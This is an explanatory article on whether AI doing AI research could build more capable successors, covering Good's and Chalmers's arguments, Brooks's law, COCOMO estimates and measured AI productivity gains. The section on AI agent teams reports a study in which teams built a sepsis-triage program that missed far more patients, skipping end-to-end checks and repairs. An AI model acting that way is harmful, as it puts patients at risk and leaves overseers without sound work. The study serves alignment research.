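# Whether human-level AI research effort could produce a more capable successor system

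## The question and the basic argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Human teams have led this work since the field began in the 1950s. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The leading companies aim to automate the rest of the research too. If they succeed, they will have human-level AI research effort, meaning AI work that matches competent human AI researchers across the whole job, at similar cost. Informed people disagree widely about whether such effort could produce a successor system, meaning the next AI system, more capable than the one that helped to build it, and about how fast capability would then rise.

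Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of improving. The loop need not accelerate. If it accelerates enough to fit years of AI progress into months or less, it is called an intelligence explosion, although some economists use that term only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

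The argument leaves out a step, which the philosopher David Chalmers spells out in *The Singularity* (2010). People would design the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine would be better at design than people are, so it could design a machine better than any that people could design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to each one after that.

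The argument depends on where the series starts. If a machine designs AI exactly as well as its makers, it follows only that it can do what they could do. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning covers the step from AI+ to AI++. The step from AI to AI+ needs a separate argument, which Chalmers bases on how the AI is built. Some methods of producing a human-level mind do not extend to producing a more intelligent one. For instance, simulating a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning, which produced today's AI systems, does seem to extend, since whoever has built a system that way can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

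Good had earlier started the series with a less capable machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined a machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", which people would educate, teach about its own construction and then ask to design a larger and far more economical machine. In another statement, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, the machine only has to be "good enough" to work on designing a better one. These versions are closer to the present question than the famous one, but Good did not explain why a good-enough machine designer should set off an explosion when good-enough human designers had not. Good guessed dates of 1978 in the 1962 essay and, as Chalmers notes, 2000 in the 1965 paper. Both were wrong, but those errors do not weaken the inference.

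### Possibility, speed and acceleration

Discussions of an intelligence explosion conflate three claims, some of which could be true without the others. The first is that human-level AI research effort can produce a better successor at all. The second is that it can do so faster than people do now. The third is that each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

Human teams have largely shown that a better successor is possible by repeatedly producing more capable systems. An AI workforce that matched them across the whole job could use the same methods. Chalmers observes that anyone who denies this must hold that human intelligence is at some limit, or that the capacity to create intelligence runs out at just the human level, and he finds neither very plausible. However, human teams made this progress during years of rapid growth in computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that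 some of the progress usually credited to better methods may have depended on that growth. It is less certain what researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

AI systems that replaced human researchers one for one, at the same pace, would not change the rate of progress. Faster progress would require more, faster or better researchers. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post written when GPT-4 was a leading model, the software engineer Steve Newman offers a rule of thumb for estimating the gain. Once AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, people can move to the other half, which is loosely equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Once AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, it is like having ten times the staff. The rule is generous, as Newman concedes in replies to readers, because the remaining tasks may be ones that only senior researchers can do, and the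 people AI has freed may be of little help with them.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, define acceleration as each increment of capability arriving more quickly than the last, and they point out that AI progress could become very fast without it. Suppose an advance that takes human researchers twelve months takes an AI workforce three, and the next advance of the same size also takes three. Progress is four times as fast as it was with human researchers, but it is not accelerating. It would be accelerating if the second advance took two months.

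Chalmers traces the extreme version of acceleration to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this scenario, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, which are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series finishes within four years. As Chalmers says, physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they leave room for a great deal of it. A loop can also fade. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every successor is more intelligent than its parent, but none is more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Whether a real loop would accelerate or fade depends on whether each advance adds research effort faster than further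 advances become harder to find.

One can accept human-level AI and still reject an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad takes roughly this position in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The paper grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth. Thorstad calculates that even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That would be remarkably fast by the standards of most technologies, but it would not be an explosion.

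### Where gains in capability come from

A laboratory can make its next model more capable by using more training compute, the computation that goes into training the model. It can also improve algorithmic efficiency, so that reaching a given capability takes less training compute. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. For example, ten times the training compute, with methods a hundred times as efficient, gives a thousand times the effective compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an advance about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

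Data is the remaining source. Models first learned from internet text and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied more on synthetic data and quick automatic checks, where a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Davidson and colleagues count data as part of software, which for them covers every improvement other than more or better chips. Newman prefers to treat data as a separate input that clever researchers cannot multiply at will.

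Most of the debate concerns software, because it has the shortest feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a new frontier model takes about three months to train. Adjustments after the main training run take much less time, while a chip factory takes years to build. Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways that better software can also enlarge the AI workforce. A laboratory that finds a way to run a model on less computation can run more copies of it on the same chips. More efficient training would let the laboratory use those chips to produce a more capable model, though it is far from clear how many ordinary researchers one such model is worth.

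Software work in an AI laboratory divides roughly into engineering, experiments and choosing ideas, though one person may do all three. Engineers write and repair the code that prepares data, spreads a training run over thousands of chips and measures the result. Their engineering productivity is how much working code and infrastructure they produce in a given time. Experiments test whether a proposed change helps, usually on models much smaller than the one the laboratory plans to release. The computation they use is called experiment compute, and it is separate from the computation for the full training run. Research taste is skill at deciding which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

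The division bears directly on Good's argument. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a notion of general intelligence, only some capacity such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at building systems with more of it. Programming ability is one candidate he offers. If building a successor took only programming, faster engineering by each system would directly speed up work on the next. If it also takes good ideas and experiments that occupy scarce chips, a laboratory with ten times the engineering output may still be held up waiting for chips. Outsiders cannot yet tell how close either case is to the truth. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring data on how companies split research spending between people, experiments and running AI workers, because nobody can properly estimate the strength of the feedback without it.

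### From one worker to millions

Why would building an AI as good as a competent researcher change anything for a frontier company, which already employs thousands of researchers? The AI seems to add only one more, which in a staff of five thousand is an increase of 0.02 per cent.

Adding one human researcher to a company would change very little. But if the new researcher is a trained model, the company can copy it without training it again, and can run as many copies as its inference compute (the computation used to run trained models) allows. The size of the new workforce then depends on chips and running costs, and hardly at all on how many models the company has trained.

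Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces, per day. To estimate how many tokens make up a day of research, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They then allow the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They conclude that one developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

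That conclusion assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems. A system good enough to match a top researcher might be much larger, or might need to reason at far greater length. But even at a hundred times the running cost, the central estimate would still be 200,000 researchers, and the cost would have to rise about four-thousandfold before the AI workforce shrank to five thousand. Running costs have also tended to fall quickly. Chan and colleagues cite findings that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware.

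Two of the calculation's assumptions are less certain. The benchmark figure measures how much text models produced during the runs, which equals a day of top-level research only if the models work at that level. The calculation also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research, although the company needs much of it for customers. Correcting these assumptions is unlikely to reduce the estimate from millions to thousands, but together they are a good reason to treat it as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

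Newman reached a similar figure by a different method. From the reported number of ChatGPT users, Newman estimated that a leading company might run about 140,000 virtual researchers at human speed. They would work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, and would also benefit from constant focus and fast communication with one another. Newman estimated that together they could do the work of perhaps one million people, about a hundred times the roughly 10,000 then contributing to the most advanced systems. Newman expected human-level AI to need much more compute than ChatGPT, but assumed that growth in the company's supply of chips would offset this.

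Neither total measures how fast a single AI researcher would think, which matters because extra copies and extra speed are not interchangeable. When each step needs the result of the one before, a hundred copies working in parallel may finish no sooner than one. A single worker running a hundred times faster would finish sooner, a gain called a serial speed-up. Large groups also lose effort to coordination and duplicated work.

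Newman grants the hundredfold workforce but doubts that it would achieve anything close to a hundred times as much. Newman cites an estimate that staff accounted for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them with cheap AI would free little money for chips. The virtual researchers would produce many more ideas than the company had computing power to test. Human-written training data would be less useful beyond the human level, and progress would be getting harder anyway. Newman could imagine the pace of progress doubling for several years, or the workforce only keeping the existing pace going for longer. Parts of the post are out of date, notably the remark that AI was then doing only routine coding, but the point about testing ideas does not depend on how well AI codes.

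Chan and colleagues recognise these constraints, but argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers, or if they worked ten times slower, so a large increase in their number or speed could plausibly matter a great deal. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks research labour hardly matters, but a weaker guide to how much an increase would help. A laboratory that lost nine tenths of its researchers would have too few people to keep its chips in use, whereas one that gained ten times as many might have no spare chips for them.

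## What large software projects show about adding effort

Software managers have been adding programmers to difficult projects since the 1960s, and some kept figures. These offer only indirect evidence about AI research, since no laboratory has ever gained a hundred times as many researchers at once. The best-known case is OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. Frederick Brooks managed the project and later drew lessons from it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and Brooks wrote that it probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966.

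### Why extra people can delay a project

Planners measured such jobs in man-months, a man-month being the work one person does in a month. Brooks objected that the unit implies people and months are interchangeable. They are interchangeable when calculating cost, but when estimating progress they are interchangeable only if workers can divide the task and never need to confer, as in reaping wheat. Some tasks cannot be divided at all, and debugging is often one of them because one fault can hide the next. Most programming can be divided, but the people doing it have to keep talking about how the parts fit together.

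Each newcomer must also learn the technology, the aims and the plan, so total training time rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. Coordination can grow much faster. If everyone must coordinate separately with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in staff brings 11,100 times as many pairs. That is the worst case, and managers and fixed interfaces exist largely so that most pairs don't have to communicate. Coordination still slows work in practice. Joel Aron of IBM, whose figures Brooks reports, studied nine large systems and found that programmers each produced about 10,000 instructions a year where they interacted very little and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. Some of that gap probably reflects harder programs, which also need more discussion.

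Suppose three people have four months to do a job of twelve person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, while the other two continue the work. Seven person-months then remain, and five people have one month to finish. Training alone makes the job about twelve days late. The team must also divide the work again, losing some of what it has done, and spend longer on testing. Brooks judges that the product will be just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

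Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks calls this an outrageous oversimplification. The law applies to people who join too late to make up for the time spent training them, and it does not imply that large teams are useless. Brooks calculated that even a team of 200 would have needed 25 years to produce OS/360.

Projects that hire early can also grow only so fast. A note to the book, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take more than seventeen years. An AI workforce could grow as fast as a company could find chips for it, and nobody has experience of absorbing workers that quickly.

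### Essential and accidental difficulty

Better tools are another way to add effort. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools used to write software, such as clumsy programming languages and slow computers. Essential difficulties come from the product itself, because somebody has to work out, in exact detail, the data, relationships and algorithms that make up the program. Brooks thought deciding precisely what to build was the hardest single part.

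Tools that remove accidental difficulty leave the essential work untouched. Unless accidental work takes more than nine tenths of all effort, removing all of it cannot make programmers ten times as productive. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computer design, under which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. As a rule of thumb, *The Mythical Man-Month* gives a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. With those proportions, instant coding would make a project only 1.2 times as fast. The planning share does not include research into new techniques.

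Brooks did not expect AI to change this, but the AI of 1986 consisted largely of rules that programmers copied from human experts. Today's agents also test, debug and propose designs, so they reduce far more than the sixth of a project spent on coding. The work Brooks called "essential" need not be done by a person, and human-level AI research effort would by definition include design and the choice of problems. Brooks's limit therefore applies to AI that speeds up engineering and leaves the rest to people.

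### How effort grows with size

The engineer Barry Boehm put numbers on the cost of size in COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model. Sullivan and Darabond (1986), in *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software*, summarise its formulas and the 63 projects behind it, which the company TRW completed between 1964 and 1979. The basic model has three forms. The one for large, complex systems with rigid interfaces and strict reliability requirements is called "embedded":

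effort in person-months = 3.6 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.20

schedule in months = 2.5 × (effort in person-months)^0.32

| Size of product | Effort | Schedule | Average staff | Team's output per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 57 person-months | 9 months | 6 | 1,100 lines |
| 100,000 lines | 904 person-months | 22 months | 41 | 4,500 lines |

Ten times the code takes about 16 times the effort, so ten times the effort produces only 6.8 times the code. This loss is much smaller than the formula for pairs would suggest, because teams organise themselves to avoid most of the possible conversations.

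These figures are rough. Sullivan and Darabond report that the basic model came within a factor of two of the true effort only 60 per cent of the time, even on the projects Boehm used to calibrate it. The model applies to products of between 2,000 and 512,000 lines. An older study in *The Mythical Man-Month* found a different exponent, 1.5, which would mean 32 times the effort for ten times the code.

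Managers can also lower the exponent. In *Ada COCOMO and the Ada Process Model*, Boehm and Royce attribute the penalty for size to the need for people to confer, serious design problems that surface late, and requirements that keep changing. They recommend that a small team settle the risks, requirements and interfaces before most of the programmers arrive. In their version of the model, which uses a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 3.6, following this advice completely lowers the exponent from 1.20 to 1.04. The estimate for a 100,000-line product then falls from 703 person-months to 336.

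In COCOMO, much of the disproportionate effort that large projects require comes from not yet knowing what to build. An AI laboratory can limit the effort spent on coordination, but it cannot settle every risk before research begins, because experiments are meant to discover something unknown. COCOMO contains no data on research, but its logic suggests that effort would rise more steeply with size in research than in well-planned engineering.

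### Software built by teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents now provide more direct evidence. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard suites.

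For a product of that size, COCOMO's embedded form gives 904 person-months, and its form for projects with looser constraints gives 521. Both give a schedule of about 22 months. The comparison favors the agents because COCOMO estimates the work needed for a finished product, and the compiler was unfinished. Even if correcting for this reduced the gains in speed and cost several-fold, they would still be very large.

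Carlini put most of the human effort into finding good test suites, watching for the agents' mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks on every change. The agents had no manager and no way to message one another. Each claimed a task by placing a text file in the shared code repository, did the work and merged the result.

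This arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them did not help. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files. A person had to find this way of dividing the job, and it depended on already having a working compiler. Researchers testing a new training method may have nothing equivalent to compare it with.

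The finished compiler had serious gaps. It could not produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it used GCC there. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, its code was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke what already worked. The model that wrote the compiler dates from early 2026, and Anthropic has built more capable models since. That model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, could not write a compiler that could compile any large real project.

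Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed (reported in Willison 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He concluded that AI coding automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship more important, which fits Brooks's distinction.

EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a project to translate Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest packing of spheres into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians had been working since 2024 from a detailed blueprint of the eight-dimensional proof. With the help of Gauss, an AI from the start-up Math, Inc., they finished that case in five days. The 24-dimensional case, at over 200,000 lines, took two weeks. As with the compiler, people had settled what would count as success before the AI wrote most of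 the code.

### Who checks the whole

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents can accomplish more in areas such as brainstorming and coding, but can also behave worse than their members would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient, and the data made it impossible to do both. The experiment compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's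 program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the two weakest models. But the gap did not always grow with capability. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

The sepsis teams were less likely than the single agent to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to attempt a repair when they did discover it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that the single agent's advantage averages 24 percentage points across models and shrinks to 4 once they account for those three behaviours. These behaviours explain the recommender results less well.

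Brooks had watched people do something similar on OS/360, where programmers had strict limits on how much memory their parts could use but none on how often those parts could fetch data from disk. Programmers who ran out of memory would split their programs into pieces that the computer fetched from disk as needed. Everyone met their memory targets, but a simulation showed one of the system's own compilers processing only five statements a minute.

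Reducing communication probably made this easier to miss. Nine agents could form 36 pairs, but the sepsis team had only eight links, all to the manager. Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This remedy takes little effort, which suggests that the agents could have checked more but didn't because of how the work was organised.

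The study bears only indirectly on research output. It covered only Claude models and measured which of two conflicting goals a team favoured, so a team that missed more patients may have done better on cost. But a laboratory that divided a training system among thousands of agents would need the same end-to-end tests, because a fault that nobody looked for could waste an expensive run.

### Why lines of code mislead

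Reports of AI's contribution to engineering often count lines of code, including lines per engineer at AI laboratories, but such counts can mean little. For example, on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 of its files compile. According to pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of those files contain the whole claim, and the rest support it.

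COCOMO's embedded formula, applied far beyond its intended range, gives about 36,000 person-years for the 17 million lines. It gives about 140 person-years for a proof a hundredth as long, which would establish the same theorem. Neither figure measures how original the proof is.

COCOMO estimates that a program with more lines takes more effort to write, and somebody then has to read, test and repair those lines. Carlini found that the agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. An engineer who deletes half of a program without losing any functionality has improved it, but their output measured in lines would be negative.

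Alpöge's proof is more informative about what AI can do with an exact specification. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines within a day, too little time for anyone to read them (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The statement to prove was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had examined it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof.

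In 1986 Brooks doubted that machine-checked proofs would save programmers labour, because proofs took so much work that only a few substantial programs had been verified. AI has greatly weakened that objection, but his other one still holds. Even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and writing a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the job.

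### Tools that improve tools

People have long used software to make better software, and the results bear on whether AI used to improve AI would keep getting better. Many compilers, for example, can compile their own source code. If a programmer adds an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 20 per cent faster, recompiling the compiler with its new version makes the compiler 20 per cent faster too. Recompiling it again brings no further gain, because the output depends on the rules in the compiler's source code, and running those rules faster does not improve them.

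Programming languages are a less extreme case. Brooks notes that most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The first move to such languages brought the biggest gain, because later languages had smaller difficulties left to remove.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose engineers design each generation of processors on computers that contain earlier ones. Faster chips allow more sophisticated simulations and let design software do more of the work, which helps engineers design the next chip. Unlike the self-compiling compiler, this loop continues, because each round brings a new design. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that Intel's growth had been slowing, and argued that other forces usually limit such feedback. Vinding adds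 that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy.

Intel is good evidence that recursive self-improvement need not accelerate. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because better chips gave Intel's engineers better tools but did not produce more or cleverer engineers. A successor system would be a better researcher as well as a better tool, so it would do the work that Intel still needed people to do, though it would still need factories and energy.

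Much of the engineering in an AI laboratory looks more like the compiler. Code that wastes less of a chip's time is valuable, but once the chip is busy, there is little left to gain. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that better infrastructure gives a fixed improvement in the rate and scale of experiments. For self-improvement to continue, the faster experiments would have to yield ideas that make the next system better at research.

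### More workers or faster workers

Brooks's findings concern human workers. AI workers could also run faster than people, which matters most when steps must be done in order. Suppose a twelve-month project consists of six months of work that can be divided perfectly among workers and six months of steps that must be done one after another. Ten times as many workers would finish it in 6.6 months, while the original team working ten times as fast would finish in 1.2 months. If three months of the sequential work were spent waiting for computers that ran no faster than before, the fast team would need 3.9 months.

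Running the same workers faster also creates no new pairs of people who need to confer. Brooks considered building OS/360 with only ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed that reduced communication would give a further factor of seven. He meant both factors as upper bounds, and the job would still have taken about ten years, so he thought small teams were too slow for really big systems. Ten AI workers with the same advantages, running ten times faster, would need about one year if the testing machines kept up.

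Copying should also reduce the time needed to train newcomers. Every copy starts with whatever the model learned in training, and a developer can give it another copy's notes, or the full record of that copy's work if the model can take in that much at once. Current systems make limited use of this. Each of Carlini's agents started with no memory of the project and spent significant time orienting itself, so Carlini told them to keep detailed progress files. The agents in the sepsis study shared neither their reasoning nor their conversation histories. Developers chose these setups and can change them.

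Adding copies of a model produces repetition in a way that adding people does not. Lambert attributes this repetition to similar models drawing on similar solutions. In Lambert's experience, a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, only some people get more from 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. With human-level AI research effort, a human supervisor would no longer have to think of the tasks. Lambert expects the models to run short of useful tasks soon too, but offers no measurement, and nobody yet knows how much different instructions or training would make copies vary.

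Research may divide more easily than an operating system does. Two teams can test separate ideas without talking, much as the compiler agents could work through hundreds of unrelated tests, and a failed experiment doesn't break anyone else's code. Software and research also differ less than they seem to in how fully the work can be specified in advance. Brooks thought it impossible to specify a modern software product fully before building and trying some versions of it, and a lot of work in an AI laboratory, such as making a known method run faster, has a clear target from the start.

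Eventually, though, the separate improvements have to go into one model, where they may interfere with each other. The work then resembles the Linux kernel case more than the list of failing tests. Lambert describes making many ideas work together as what the best researchers do. Extra agents can help with this only if someone finds a way to test the parts separately.

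## Measured effects of AI on engineering output

It is easier to measure how much AI speeds up one engineer than how well thousands of agents would combine their work, because the same engineer can do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known such trial in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Today's agents can do far more unaided than the tools of that time, so the result no longer describes current AI. The trial still matters because the programmers believed AI had made them faster, which suggests that self-reported speedups may be unreliable.

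### METR's trials

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

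The developers had to define each task before the coin toss. Some earlier field studies instead counted lines of code or code changes, and those counts can rise merely because AI writes longer code or people split a job into smaller pieces.

Tasks took developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists had forecast a 39 per cent saving and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

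Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that many of the causes were specific to the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers already knew the projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. A researcher at an AI laboratory who needs a quick script for one experiment works under very different conditions.

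In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group. The first trial's estimate of a 19 per cent slowdown also had a wide interval, from 2 to 39 per cent.

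METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another did not complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

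The missing people and tasks are probably those AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, raises the overall estimate from a 6 per cent speed-up to about 20 per cent. Its author chose values that favoured high speed-ups to see how much selection might matter, and does not offer 20 per cent as a best guess.

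Researchers can also study records of people's ordinary work, without taking AI away from anyone. In another study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time people actually spent. By this estimate, the tasks went between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. But staff had chosen to give these tasks to an agent, and a person who does a third of their work 13 times as fast is much less than 13 times as productive overall. METR's *Notes* present the method as a way to set an upper bound on productivity gains.

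### Code output at Anthropic

Unlike the volunteers in METR's two trials, Anthropic's staff build frontier models, and the company has published figures on their output. *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

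Two later figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to the wording quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

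These figures may not be comparable. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If the 45-fold figure measures the same thing, output then grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, after growing by only about 40 per cent in the quarter before. Better models and larger teams of agents might explain a jump of that size, but so might a change in what Anthropic counts. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic had earlier explained that its leaders' estimates of 90 per cent or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80 per cent figure covered only lines merged to production.

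Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It also says that it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count. The value of the extra code is still hard to judge. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes made the system more reliable but did not save four years of anybody's time.

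The quality of AI-written code is a smaller problem than it was. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Outside the company, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. The eightfold figure largely avoids this problem because it counts only code that Anthropic accepted.

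### What staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it finds the result broadly plausible.

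In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because it had fewer than 20 respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The 130-person poll is much larger, but it still asks people to imagine how much they would have done without AI, and participants in METR's first trial got that wrong by about 40 percentage points.

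METR (2026) argues that such surveys should ask about the value of people's work, not its speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour when it would have taken a week by hand. If the display was not worth a week of work, the researcher has gained less than a week's worth of research. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys compare speeds on the tasks they now choose to do, many of which they chose because AI had made them quick. The wording of the March poll reduces this problem to some extent.

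In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

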